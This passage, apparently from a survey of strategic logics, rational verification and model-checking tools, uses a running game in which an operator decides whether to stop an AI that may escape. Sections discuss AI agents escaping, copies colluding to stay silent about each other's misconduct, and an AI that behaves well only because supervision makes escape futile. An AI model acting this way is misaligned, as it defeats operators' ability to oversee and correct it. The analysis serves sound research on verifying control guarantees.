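Brice gives the contrasting example of a self-driving car that must not cause anyone's death and, subject to that, should reach its destination in a reasonable time. If all other drivers conspired to kill the passenger, the best plan would be to keep the car locked in the garage. Similarly, the operator who stops the system in the first round is safe but gets no work from the AI.

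Goranko and Ju (2021) argue in *A Logic for Conditional Local Strategic Reasoning* that reasoning about arbitrary opponents is "seldom applicable in practice" outside purely adversarial games. For example, nobody can predict every manoeuvre of other drivers, but nearly all of them want to avoid a crash.

A defender of worst-case reasoning can reply that the garage is not the only option. The modeller can limit what other drivers *do*, for example by assuming that they stop at red lights, and look for a plan that works against anything else they might do. People can check such assumptions by watching traffic. But some drivers run red lights, and the guarantee doesn't cover what happens then.

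The worse an escape would be, the surer the operator has to be about the AI's goal. Suppose a system that runs forever is worth 1 to her, stopping it at once is worth 0, and an escape is worth −c. If p is the probability that the AI will always work, waiting forever has a higher expected value than stopping at once when p − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c/(1 + c). This threshold is 1/2 for c = 1 and 0.999 for c = 999.

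### When no response counts as rational

Rational verification trivially approves a strategy if the other agents have no equilibrium, a problem that Brice calls the "temptation of chaos". In Brice's example, the player under test has no choices and always receives 0, yet she passes a test that requires her to receive more than 1.

A small game shows how this can happen. Suppose the operator's strategy allows two AI agents, A and B, to escape with certainty. Once outside, they take turns, starting with A, and on each turn the agent can pass or end the game. Their payoffs are long-run averages.

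| Result | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass forever | 2 | 0 |
| A ends the game | 1 | 2 |
| B ends the game | 0 | 1 |

No subgame-perfect equilibrium exists:

- If B would never end the game, A does best to pass forever. But then B would gain by ending it.
- If B would end the game on some later turn, A does best to end it first. But then B would gain by passing when that turn comes, because A is about to end the game.

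The operator's strategy therefore passes a check based on subgame-perfect equilibria for the goal G ¬escaped, although the agents escape on every run. A check based on Nash equilibria correctly fails the strategy, because if B plans to end the game whenever it can, A's best reply is to end it at once, and these plans form a Nash equilibrium in which both agents have escaped.

Brice's repair uses near-equilibria to test a strategy against responses that are as rational as possible. In an *ε-equilibrium*, no agent can gain more than ε by changing its own strategy. Brice proves that every game with long-run average payoffs has a smallest ε for which a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium exists. A strategy passes the test if the property holds in every subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium for that ε. In the example, suppose both agents plan to end the game whenever they can. A cannot gain by changing its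 plan, and B can gain exactly 1 by passing. Under every other pair of plans, some agent can gain at least 1 by changing its plan, so the smallest ε is 1. The agents have escaped in all the near-equilibria with this ε, so the operator's strategy now correctly fails the test.

A drawback of the repair is that its result depends on the units of each agent's payoffs, because the same ε applies to all agents. "Both pass forever" is a near-equilibrium in the example, since B could gain only 1 by ending the game. If we multiply B's payoffs by 10, the smallest ε is still 1, but B could now gain 10, so passing forever is no longer a near-equilibrium. Ordinary equilibria don't change when we rescale one agent's payoffs. To use near-equilibria, the modeller has to compare how strongly different agents prefer one outcome to another.

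### Restricting strategies without an equilibrium

Several logics take a position between assuming hostile opponents and assuming rational ones. Li and colleagues give the example of two vehicles at a crossing, each of which can move or wait in every round. If both move at the start, they crash. Once one has crossed, the other can cross safely. For each vehicle, crossing is the best outcome and crashing is the worst.

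Bulling, Jamroga and Dix developed ATL with plausibility, in which the modeller specifies a set of plausible combinations of strategies and asks what agents can achieve if they play only those. If the set contains only combinations in which the second vehicle gives way, the first can ensure that it crosses. Li and colleagues object that the model contains no preferences, so nothing in it explains why these strategies are rational. Leaving out preferences can also be an advantage, since the set may reflect traffic rules or habits that have little to do with anybody's goals.

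The modeller's choice of set matters. Suppose the set contains exactly the Nash equilibria. No equilibrium has both vehicles moving at the start, so if the first vehicle moves, the only combinations left are those in which the second waits. The first vehicle can therefore "make sure" that it crosses first. The second can do the same by the same argument, but if both move at the start, they crash. Superadditivity, the law that separate coalitions can combine their abilities, fails because one vehicle's choice restricts the other's.

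In Li and colleagues' own logic, a coalition has a *rational* ability if it can ensure the goal without any member using a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another gives the agent a strictly better result whatever the others do. The first vehicle has a rational ability to avoid a crash in the next step, by waiting. It has no rational ability to ensure that it ever crosses, because the other vehicle may wait just as long and then move at the same moment.

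This definition restricts only the coalition's strategies and leaves its opponents free to do anything. Every rational ability is therefore also an ordinary one, so the definition cannot show that the car can get out of the garage. It is useful for excluding guarantees that a member of the coalition would have no reason to carry out.

Restricting the opponents in the same way would not help at the crossing, where neither moving at once nor waiting forever is dominated. In the running game, it would rule out nothing, since all the AI's strategies lead to the same result against an operator who stops at once. *Weak* dominance is more useful here. One strategy weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every case and better in some. If the AI wants the system to run forever, always working weakly dominates every plan that involves leaving. An operator who waits forever is then safe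 from an AI that avoids weakly dominated strategies, even if the AI has no idea what she will do, whereas an equilibrium would require its plan to be a best reply to hers.

Li and colleagues also mention research on *best-effort* strategies, which are useful when no strategy guarantees success. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy succeeds in all the same cases and some additional ones. If the operator wants the system to run forever, waiting forever is best-effort, because it succeeds if the AI always works, and no strategy succeeds otherwise. When some strategy does guarantee success, only strategies that guarantee it are best-effort.

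Goranko and Ju instead make ability conditional on the other agent's goal. For example, Bob wants to meet Alice, who is coming to campus and doesn't know about his plan. If he knows nothing else, he can be sure of meeting her only by standing at the campus's one entrance. If he knows that she will meet her supervisor, who is in his office all day, he can wait outside the office. Their logic can express claims of the form "for every action of Alice that guarantees her goal, Bob has an action that guarantees his".

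Suppose the AI's goal in the running game is that it has not escaped after the next round. Only working guarantees this, and the operator can respond by waiting, which keeps the system running. Without the condition that the AI chooses an action that guarantees its goal, she cannot ensure this outcome. But if the AI's goal is to escape, no action guarantees success, so the conditional claim is trivially true for any operator goal, which is the temptation of chaos again in a one-round game.

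### Assumptions that fail a little

A guarantee that rests on an assumption about behaviour usually has the form "if the assumption always holds, the goal always holds". After a single breach, the statement is true whatever happens next. Murano, Neider and Zimmermann, in *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, replace true and false with five degrees to which "always p" can hold:

1. p is always true.
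2. p is always true from some point on.
3. p is true infinitely often.
4. p is true at least once.
5. p is never true.

The conditional is fully true when the goal holds to at least the same degree as the assumption. Otherwise, its value is the degree to which the goal holds. For example, utility companies must keep a power grid stable if consumers stay within agreed limits. If consumers exceed the limits a few times and then stop, the companies must still make the grid stable from some point on. Model checking for this extension still takes polynomial time, as it does for ATL.

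Waiting forever is not a robust strategy in the running game. If the assumption is that the AI doesn't leave, one breach lowers the assumption only to the second degree, but the escape is permanent, so "not escaped" drops to the fourth. An operator who could bring the system back after each escape would do much better. One limitation of the scale is that it treats a million breaches the same as one, provided they eventually stop.

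### What the assumptions mean for trained AI agents

Drivers have obvious reasons to avoid a crash, and companies to avoid losing money. The designer of a trained AI agent knows its training objective, but can't be sure from that what the agent will pursue in a new situation. An AI can be dangerous without being hostile. The AI in the earlier equilibrium example wants only to avoid being stopped, so it loses nothing by escaping from an operator who always waits. The operator therefore has to rule out both an AI that wants to escape and one that doesn't care whether it does. If she cannot rule out any goal, she has to allow for an AI that is indifferent to everything. Every action is rational for such an AI, so rational verification gives the same answer as worst-case verification.

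Collusion is another problem. Suppose two AI agents can each report the other's misconduct, and their payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with silence as cooperation. Both agents report in equilibrium, so the scheme passes rational verification. But two copies of one model may well make the same choice, and if they do, they are better off staying silent. The table shows which approaches would take this possibility into account.

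| Approach | What it assumes about the AI agents | Allows for joint silence? |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Their possible actions are in the model | yes |
| Plausible strategies | Their strategies are in the modeller's set | only if the set includes it |
| No dominated strategies | Their goals are known, and each avoids plans that are worse in every case | no |
| Nash equilibrium | Their goals are known, and each replies optimally to the other | no |
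| Core | Their goals are known, and they can make binding agreements | yes |

Copies may also share a bias and make the same mistake at the same time. Approaches that rely on known goals do not cover this, because the agents gain nothing from the mistake.

Rationality also involves an attitude to risk. Brice considers a bet that loses €100 with probability 99/100 and wins €10,000 with probability 1/100. It yields €1 on average, but few people would prefer it to a certain €1. If an attacker can restart as often as he likes, Brice suggests modelling him as an extreme optimist, who values a bet by its best outcome. The same model would suit an AI agent that can try to escape in many separate sessions.

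### Evidence for a rationality assumption

An agent's behaviour is evidence about its goal only in situations where different goals would lead to different choices. Suppose the operator sees the AI's choice in each round and can stop it before it escapes. An AI that wants to escape gains nothing by trying, so it may work as steadily as one that wants to work. Years of good behaviour under such supervision would not distinguish the two. A more informative test would let the AI believe it could escape, while keeping it where it could do no harm.

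A rational agent must also be competent at pursuing its goal. The smaller language model in Albayaydh and Zhao's second-price auctions almost never bid its exact valuation, although bidding that amount weakly dominates every other bid. Even the modest assumption that agents avoid weakly dominated strategies was therefore false for that model.

Tests of single agents cannot show whether several would collude, so the operator has to test copies together. The number of tests she needs depends on the stakes. If she needs 95% confidence that an AI tries to escape in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses, she needs about 3,000 independent trials without an attempt. Repeated trials of one model in similar situations are not independent, so 3,000 of them would provide less evidence than 3,000 independent trials.

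## How hard strategic specifications are to check

Unlike ATL, Strategy Logic can express equilibria and compare plans, but an engineer can use a specification only if a computer can check whether it is true. Complexity theory describes how the time or memory needed for this check grows with the size of the game and the length of the formula. Its results are for the worst case, so a particular system may be much easier to check. A problem is *complete* for a complexity class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

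### ATL and the number of agents

The ATL algorithm goes through the game's transitions once for each operator in the formula, so its running time is proportional to the size of the game times the length of the formula. ATL model checking is therefore in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

However, the game itself may be enormous. Suppose there are ten agents, each with ten states and two actions. A state of the whole game specifies the state of every agent, so the game has 10¹⁰ (ten billion) states. The agents have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint actions in each state, which makes about ten trillion transitions. If each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, ten tables with 20 entries each describe the whole game. An eleventh agent adds one more table but multiplies the number of transitions by 20.

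The complexity of ATL therefore depends on how we measure the game. In *Model Checking Abilities of Agents*, Jamroga and Dix count states and agents instead of transitions, which makes the problem Δ₃ᴾ-complete. A problem is in Δ₃ᴾ if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time when given immediate answers to questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?" If five of the ten agents form a coalition, a single step raises such a question, with 32 joint actions and 32 replies to each. Jamroga warns in *Easy Yet Hard* that measuring the same problem differently can give different complexity results, and that these are often far from what users experience in practice.

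Model checkers usually receive the compact description. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge's result that checking ATL is EXPTIME-complete for systems written in the input language of Mocha, an early model checker. This means that checking takes exponential time in the worst case and that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, which nobody has proved for NP-complete problems.

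A game can be described more compactly when some of its agents are interchangeable. *Concurrent Game Structures with Roles* (Pedersen, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues, 2013) groups such agents into roles, so the size of the game is exponential in the number of roles instead of the number of agents. In one example, a network of sensors raises an alarm if at least k of them detect something. Only the number of sensors that report matters, so ten sensors need 11 cases instead of 1,024 joint actions. Grouping doesn't help if every agent is different.

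### Why ATL* needs automata

In ATL*, the current state may not show how close a coalition is to its goal. For example, the robot that has to visit both rooms off a corridor has to keep track of which ones it has visited. The algorithm therefore has to record progress toward the goal, as in rational verification. It does this by translating the goal into an *automaton*, a machine that reads a run state by state. The robot's automaton needs four states: neither room visited, only the left, only the right, and both.

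The model checker then combines the game with the automaton. In the tool from *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025), the result is a *parity game*, in which every position has a number and the coalition wins if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even.

The automaton can be much larger than the formula. Suppose a system issues n-digit binary codes during the day, and somebody enters a code in the evening. The goal is that the system issued this code earlier. A formula can express this by comparing one digit at a time, so it stays short. But the automaton has to keep track of which codes the system has issued, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of codes. With five digits, there are 32 codes and about 4.3 billion sets.

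An automaton that could guess in the morning which code will matter would need to store only that one. The coalition cannot rely on such guesses because it has to choose its actions as the run unfolds. ATL* model checking is therefore 2EXPTIME-complete. The doubly exponential growth comes from the formula, and for a fixed formula the time is polynomial in the size of the game.

### Why alternating quantifiers are expensive in SL

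An SL formula can also switch repeatedly between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy". The algorithm of Mogavero and colleagues represents a strategy as a tree of all possible histories, each labelled with an action, and uses automata that read such trees. To remove a quantifier, it builds a new automaton that guesses the strategy's actions, and this automaton can be exponentially larger than the previous one. Adjacent quantifiers of the same kind can share one such step, but each switch can add another exponential to the automaton's size.

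Model checking for SL is *non-elementary*, which means that no fixed number of exponentials bounds the memory needed for all formulas. This holds for any algorithm, because Mogavero and colleagues prove that formulas with k switches can require k-fold exponential memory. Starting from 2 and repeatedly raising 2 to the previous result gives 4, 16, 65,536 and then a number with 19,729 digits.

Many useful formulas switch only a few times between "some strategy" and "every strategy". The Nash equilibrium formula switches once, from the agents' strategies to all the alternatives. For a fixed formula, checking takes time polynomial in the size of the game, as with ATL*. For one-goal SL, where an algorithm can choose actions one history at a time, the automaton is only exponential in the length of the formula, regardless of the number of switches.

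### Partial information without memory

Under imperfect information, a model checker has to guess a whole strategy and then check it. Memoryless strategies, at least, are short enough to guess. To check one, the algorithm deletes every transition the strategy would never use and tests whether the goal holds on all the remaining runs, as *I Would If I Could* (2026) explains. But there can be many strategies to check. An operator with three actions and a panel with 20 possible readings has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, memoryless strategies.

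This makes ATL model checking Δ₂ᴾ-complete. A problem is in Δ₂ᴾ if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time when each answer to an NP question, such as "is there a strategy that passes this check?", counts as one step. Jamroga and Dix proved the completeness result in *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed ∆P2-complete*, having earlier published a different answer.

When a game is described compactly, even a memoryless strategy can be exponentially long, because it needs an action for each of exponentially many observations. He and colleagues compare the two ways of describing the game.

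| Logic (partial information, memoryless) | Game written out in full | Compact description |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition logic, objective ability | P | PSPACE |
| Coalition logic, subjective ability | between NP and Δ₂ᴾ | P^NEXP |
| ATL | Δ₂ᴾ | P^NEXP |
| ATL* | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| SL with knowledge operators | PSPACE | AEXP(poly) |

P^NEXP is like Δ₂ᴾ, except that the oracle can answer questions that require guessing and checking something exponentially long. AEXP(poly) also allows the guesses to alternate between "some" and "every", as quantifiers in SL do. When games are described compactly, checking ATL* is no harder than checking ATL, because writing out the game already takes exponential time.

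He and colleagues also correct an earlier claim by Huang, Chen and Su that ATL with compact descriptions is only NEXP-complete. NEXP covers questions that one good guess can answer. But a formula can also be used to state that a coalition lacks an ability, and guessing a strategy cannot show that none exists.

The first two rows differ because an objective ability to bring about something in the next step requires one joint action in the current state, while a subjective ability requires a plan for every state that some member considers possible. Other members may be able to tell these states apart, so each may need a different action in each state.

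#### Memoryless opponents

In the standard version of SL with memoryless strategies, the opponents are memoryless too, because every agent follows the same kind of strategy. If the corridor robot is the opponent, the formula "whatever strategy the robot follows, it never visits both rooms" is therefore true, even though a robot that can remember which room it has visited could easily visit both. ATL* gives the right answer because it requires only the coalition's strategies to be memoryless.

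He and colleagues solve this problem with a version of SL that can leave some agents without a strategy, so that a formula covers all their possible behaviour. Checking this version is no harder than checking standard SL with memoryless strategies. An engineer who uses SL to certify a safety guarantee should check that the formula covers all of the opponent's possible behaviour.

### The main results

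This table covers games written out in full. Its last row comes from Dima and Ţiplea (2011), *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

| Logic | Information | Strategies | Cost of model checking | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | perfect | either kind | P-complete | Alur and colleagues |
| ATL* | perfect | perfect recall | 2EXPTIME-complete | Alur and colleagues |
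| One-goal SL | perfect | perfect recall | 2EXPTIME-complete | Mogavero and colleagues |
| Boolean-goal SL | perfect | perfect recall | between 2EXPTIME and non-elementary | Mogavero and colleagues |
| Nested-goal SL, full SL | perfect | perfect recall | non-elementary | Mogavero and colleagues |
| ATL | imperfect | memoryless | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | Jamroga and Dix |
| ATL*, full SL | imperfect | memoryless | PSPACE-complete | He and colleagues |
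| ATL, coalitions of one agent | imperfect | perfect recall | EXPTIME-complete | Bulling and colleagues |
| ATL, and so also ATL* and SL | imperfect | perfect recall | undecidable | Dima and Ţiplea |

The PSPACE-complete problems remain PSPACE-complete even with perfect information. ATL* with an empty coalition can express ordinary temporal formulas about all runs, which are PSPACE-complete to check. SL can encode any statement of the form "there is a value of x such that for every value of y there is a value of z..." using a single agent who chooses between two next states, and deciding whether such statements are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

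Equilibrium questions and logics with budgets have their own costs, given earlier.

### Why perfect recall makes the problem undecidable

Alur and colleagues announced the last result in the table based on unpublished work by Yannakakis, and Dima and Ţiplea later published the first proof. They turn any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with an unlimited tape, into a game with three agents. Agents 1 and 2 can ensure that the game never reaches an error state if and only if the machine runs forever when started on an empty tape. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it does, so no algorithm can decide for every game whether the ATL formula holds.

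The proof spreads the machine's tape over different histories. Agent 3 sees everything and sometimes chooses between two branches, so many different histories are possible after the same number of rounds. Each represents one cell of the tape or the gap between two cells. Agent 1 cannot tell a cell from the gap to its right, and agent 2 cannot tell that gap from the next cell. Suppose the machine is at a certain cell and its next move is to the right:

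1. In the history for that cell, agent 1 has to announce the machine's correct move, because any other action leads to the error state.
2. The gap to the right looks the same to agent 1, so it has to make the same announcement there. This takes the game to a state that records the move.
3. In that state, agent 2 has to repeat the announcement to avoid an error.
4. The next cell looks the same to agent 2, so it has to make the announcement there too, and the machine is now at that cell.

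For moves to the left, the agents swap roles. Agent 3's choices keep producing new blank cells, so the tape never runs out. If the machine halts, the agents have no correct move to announce and cannot avoid an error. Although the strategies are not especially complicated, the problem is difficult because what agent 1 does in one history limits what agent 2 can do in another, which limits agent 1 in a third, and so on without end.

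### Restrictions that make the problem decidable

Requiring agents to take turns does not help, because Bulling and colleagues note that the proof still works for turn-based games. Other restrictions do.

**A single agent.** One agent cannot form such a chain, because it only has to act the same way in histories that look the same to it. The algorithm can track the set of states that the agent considers possible. A game with n states has fewer than 2ⁿ such sets, which explains the exponential time. Restricting the problem to one agent rules out teams, unless their members share all their observations, as in the version by Dima and colleagues with a supervisor. The problem also gets harder if agents keep what they have learned when a formula asks about their later abilities. Bulling and colleagues show that it becomes k-EXPTIME-complete for formulas with k levels of nested abilities, with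 worst-case time growing as a tower of k exponentials.

**Hierarchical information.** *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that the problem is decidable if the agents can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees. Any two histories that look the same to the better-informed agent then also look the same to the other, so the chain stays within one group of histories that the less-informed agent cannot tell apart. For example, a supervisor who sees both digits of a stop code can be ranked above an operator who sees one, but two operators who each see a different digit cannot be ranked.

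**Public actions.** Suppose everyone sees every action and only the starting state is secret, as in a card game with open bidding. The starting state and the actions determine everything that follows, so the actions seen so far fit only one history for each starting state, and the chain cannot be longer than the list of starting states. This assumption rules out private messages, secret ballots and an AI that can act without the operator noticing.

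**Bounded memory.** An agent with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many strategies, so an algorithm can try them all. A strategy that works also works for an agent with more memory, but failing to find one does not rule out success with more memory. Requiring finite memory without setting a limit does not help, because a search through ever larger memories never ends if no strategy works.

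**A fixed number of rounds.** Fixing the number of rounds also leaves finitely many strategies, though possibly a great many. An operator with two possible readings and three actions in each of ten rounds has 3²⁰⁴⁶ strategies, a number with 977 digits. The result does not cover what happens after the last round.

Requiring runs to be finite, without a fixed limit on their length, does not make model checking decidable under imperfect information and perfect recall. If a run may end in any state, the agents in Dima and Ţiplea's game must still avoid an error at every point, so the undecidability proof also works here. With perfect information, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli found that their tool ran substantially faster on finite runs, which need simpler automata, but model checking ATL* is still 2EXPTIME-complete.

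## What the model checkers have handled

The complexity results describe the worst case. To find out how large a game a computer can check in practice, researchers have built model checkers and timed them. The table lists the main general-purpose tools. (PRISM-games and EVE, described earlier, specialise in chance and equilibria.)

| Tool | Formulas it accepts | Main techniques |
|---|---|---|
| MOCHA | ATL | decision diagrams |
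| MCMAS | ATL, knowledge operators | decision diagrams |
| MCMAS-SLK | Strategy Logic (SL) with knowledge operators | decision diagrams |
| MCMAS-SL[1G] | one-goal SL | decision diagrams, parity games |
| STV | ATL with imperfect information | approximation, smaller models |
| CGAAL | ATL | on-the-fly search |
| ATL\*AS | ATL\* | decision diagrams, parity games |
| VITAMIN | ATL, NatATL | checking of proposed strategies |

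MOCHA takes systems built from modules. In the input language of MCMAS, the user describes a system of agents by listing each agent's local states and actions, when each action is available, and how the local state changes. ATL\*AS accepts models in a version of this language, and CGAAL has its own input language.

### Decision diagrams

Many of these tools represent whole sets of a game's states by *binary decision diagrams* instead of storing the states one by one. These diagrams work like flow charts of yes-or-no questions and merge branches that continue in the same way. A system of 40 switches has about 550 billion states in which an even number of switches are on, but a diagram for this set needs only 79 questions, because all that matters after each switch is whether the count so far is even or odd. The ATL algorithm can work on such diagrams directly.

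The order of the questions can greatly affect how many a diagram needs. To describe the states in which the first 20 switches match the last 20, a diagram needs 60 questions if it covers each matching pair together, but about 3 million if it covers all of the first 20 switches before the others.

*MCMAS-SLK* (Čermák, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2014) extended MCMAS to SL with memoryless strategies. Its algorithm computes pairs of a state and a choice of strategies, so the diagrams have to encode strategies as well as states.

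One test was the dining cryptographers protocol, which lets a group find out whether one of them paid for dinner without revealing who. The property to check was that, if one of them paid, each of the others learns this but not who it was. The tool checked it both as an ordinary temporal formula and as an SL formula.

| Cryptographers | Reachable states | Temporal formula | SL formula |
|---|---|---|---|
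| 10 | 45,056 | 0.30 | 2.11 |
| 13 | 458,752 | 0.11 | 32.41 |
| 15 | 2.1 million | 0.33 | 171.61 |
| 17 | 9.4 million | 0.13 | 768.34 |

The SL formula begins with "for every strategy" for every agent, so it means almost the same as the temporal formula, which says that the property holds on every run. With 17 cryptographers, checking the SL formula took nearly 6,000 times as long as checking the temporal one.

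In the other test, which did need strategies, several agents share a cake and the environment decides who gets which piece. The formula is true if the environment has a strategy under which the agents have at least one Nash equilibrium and every equilibrium gives each agent a fair share. The tool found such a strategy for two agents and a cake of size 2. It failed with a cake of size 3, although that game has only 29 reachable states. Encoding the game took 105 yes-or-no variables, most of them for strategies, and some diagrams grew to about a billion nodes.

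### From ATL\* to parity games

Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli presented ATL\*AS at the 2026 AAMAS conference as the first tool for full ATL\*. To build the parity game described earlier, the tool splits every round into two steps. The coalition chooses its actions, then the other agents choose theirs, knowing what the coalition chose.

For example, the formula ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G F running means that the operator can make sure that the system is running infinitely often. Positions in which the system is running get the number 0, and all others get 1. The goal is then met exactly when the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. The operator loses this parity game, because the AI may leave if she waits, and the system never runs again if she stops it.

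The tool also has a simpler method for finite runs, which was tested on the synthetic benchmark. In this benchmark, agents operate a counter with a maximum value and a maximum number of steps, and the formula is true if agent A can make the counter reach its maximum. The version that lists states one by one took more than 27 hours for almost 500,000 states, while the version that uses decision diagrams took less than an hour and a half for more than 3 million states.

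A second experiment kept the game at about 1,000 states and lengthened a formula of the form "eventually p₁, and from the next step eventually p₂, and so on". Running time grew linearly with the number of parts up to 11 and exponentially from 12. With 19 parts, all three programs that ATL\*AS uses to build automata ran out of resources. The tool had already handled a game 3,000 times larger, so the failure was due to the length of the formula.

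Under the definition for finite runs, a guarantee covers only runs that end, so a coalition that can keep the game from ending can "guarantee" anything. Suppose the running game ends on reaching *stopped* or *escaped*, and the operator has the free *block* action from the discussion of long-run averages. She can block forever, so ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F escaped is true. The benchmark avoids this problem by limiting the number of steps.

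For infinite runs, the comparison was with MCMAS-SL[1G]. A scheduler and several processes share a resource, and the property checked is that each process can ensure it never waits forever. Times are in seconds.

| Processes | States | ATL\*AS | MCMAS-SL[1G] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 49 | 3.17 | 234 |
| 6 | 257 | 21.4 | 60,851 |

With six processes, ATL\*AS was about 2,800 times faster than the older tool, which took 17 hours. That speedup is somewhat less than the "four orders of magnitude" in the paper, and the game is still tiny. The formula is also a weak test of the scheduler, because a process can stop waiting by giving up.

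### Two defenders against an attacker

The most realistic test of ATL\*AS has five servers, one attacker and two automated defenders that share a budget. The attacker can scan a server, break in and gain administrator rights. The defenders can monitor a server, remove malicious processes or restore the whole machine, and each of these actions uses part of their budget. Checking the goal ⟨⟨Attacker⟩⟩F G compromised took less than an hour on models with over a million states.

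Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also searched budgets from 1 to 20 for the smallest that lets the defenders guarantee that a server does not remain compromised after ten steps. That budget depends on the rule that turns a defender's observations into a level of suspicion, which limits the defender's actions.

| Rule for suspicion | Smallest sufficient budget |
|---|---|
| Proportional to the weight of the evidence | 10 |
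| Maximum suspicion at any critical sign | 12 |
| Weighted evidence with fixed thresholds | 14 |
| Number of different kinds of sign | 14 |

These budgets are probably too low for real defenders. ATL\* assumes perfect information, and the rules restrict only which actions a defender may take, so its choice among the permitted actions can still depend on the full state, including where the attacker is. A defender who has to guess which server to monitor may need a larger budget.

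The formula is also weak for this scenario, in which the attacker wants to steal confidential data. On a finite run, "eventually always not compromised" is true if the server is not compromised in the last state. The defenders can therefore satisfy the formula by restoring a server after the attacker has copied everything on it.

### Searching only as far as necessary

The standard ATL algorithm finds all the states in which a formula is true, even if the user cares about only one. *CGAAL* (Carlsen, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2023) starts from that state and explores the game only until the answer is certain. To check ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped in the state *running*, it can try the operator's action "stop", find that both of the AI's replies lead to *stopped*, and finish without examining what happens if the operator waits.

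The test games were a standoff between cowboys, a network whose members spread news by calling each other, and four robots that cross a grid without crashing. Typical questions were whether one cowboy can make sure he survives (he cannot) and whether everyone in the network can learn all the news within ten calls. Each check had a limit of two hours and 128 GB of memory. Searching on the fly was often about ten times faster than computing all the states. It lost this advantage when no early answer was possible, for instance when three of the robots could not force the result being checked.

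Carlsen and colleagues report that CGAAL was often 10 to 1,000 times faster than PRISM-games. They call the comparison unfair because PRISM-games is designed for games with chance. It is also unfair because their charts show CGAAL's best time from runs with 1 to 32 threads, while PRISM-games always had one. Extra threads alone made CGAAL as much as 10 to 100 times faster, so they may explain much of the difference.

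### Approximate answers

With imperfect information, the step-by-step algorithm can report an ability that a coalition lacks or miss one that it has. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* replaces it with two calculations. If the first finds an ability, the coalition has it, and if the second finds none, the coalition lacks it.

- **The upper bound** pretends that the coalition will see everything from now on. If every member knows that the coalition could succeed even then, the upper bound is true. If it is false, the coalition certainly lacks the ability.
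- **The lower bound** works backwards like the ATL algorithm, but treats all states that look alike as a block. It adds a block only if one uniform strategy leads from every state in it to states already found. If the lower bound is true, the coalition certainly has the ability.

For coalitions with several members, a block contains all the states that their common knowledge leaves open.

The stop-code game shows the possible results for an operator who wants to stop the system.

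| What the operator's panel shows | Lower bound | Upper bound | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code | true | true | she can |
| No code, and it may be broken so that no code works | false | false | she cannot |
| No code, but one of the two codes works | false | true | unknown |

The true answer in the third row is that she cannot. The lower bound may also miss abilities that exist. This happens if a state along the way looks the same as one that the coalition's strategy would never reach, because the lower bound requires success from both.

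For one agent, both bounds take time proportional to the size of the game times the length of the formula. On a small voting model with 50,625 states, generating the model took 14 seconds, and computing the bounds took 23 seconds and 0.8 seconds. Both bounds were true, so the formula is true. An exact check of the same formula took 15 seconds on a model with 225 states and timed out on one with 3,375. For a second formula, which was false, the exact check took 0.12 seconds on the largest model.

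STV offers these bounds and other ways to avoid a full search. According to *STV+Reductions* (2023), it can apply partial-order reduction (described earlier), check whether a smaller model gives a coalition the same abilities as a larger one, and search directly for a winning strategy. It displays the strategy if it finds one.

*Three-valued abstraction* simplifies the game, rather than the calculation, by merging similar states. Its answers can be "true", "false" or "unknown". Suppose there are 1,000 running states, one for each stop code the panel can display. If the operator can stop the system from all of them, the tool can merge them into one state and return "true". If the stop button is broken in some of them, the tool returns "unknown" for the merged state and has to separate those states from the rest.

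### Strategies proposed by a language model

The language-model method of Aruta and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its 92% success rate, also combines a test for "yes" with a test for "no". It looks for natural strategies (short lists of rules) with a total complexity of at most k.

1. The language model receives the game, the coalition, the goal and k, and proposes a list of rules for each member.
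2. A program rejects proposals in the wrong format, such as those that refer to actions that do not exist.
3. VITAMIN checks whether the strategy stays within k and achieves the goal whatever the other agents do.
4. If the proposal fails, or there is none, VITAMIN checks whether the coalition has any strategy at all, however complicated. If it does, the language model gets feedback and a second attempt.

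A strategy that passes step 3 proves that the coalition has the ability, but a failed search does not rule it out. Step 4 can prove in some cases that the coalition lacks the ability, because a coalition with no strategy at all has no simple one.

The 92% success rate is based on 1,411 problems. In 41 of them the language model proposed a strategy that failed, and in 72 it proposed none although the coalition had some strategy. Aruta and colleagues left out another 51 outputs that exceeded the length limit. Counting these as failures lowers the rate to 89%. However, some of the 72 answers may have been correct, since the coalition may have had no strategy simple enough.

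The older tool NatSTV, which tries every natural strategy, took 0.8 seconds for a game with 6 states and 313 seconds for one with 12, and timed out at 14. The new method took about 70 seconds with 6 states and 200 seconds with 50 in the earlier k = 100 case. Unlike the new method, NatSTV's exhaustive search can prove that no simple strategy exists. A higher k makes that search much longer, but for the language model it only makes more answers acceptable.

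### What the experiments measure

Most of these models are games that researchers can enlarge by changing a number, such as the number of cowboys or the width of the grid. Enlarging them is a reasonable way to measure how quickly a tool slows down as they grow, but it doesn't test whether the tool finds mistakes. None of the experiments in this section found a flaw in a system that people use, and the answer was often clear in advance. The budgets for the defenders come closest to a practical result.

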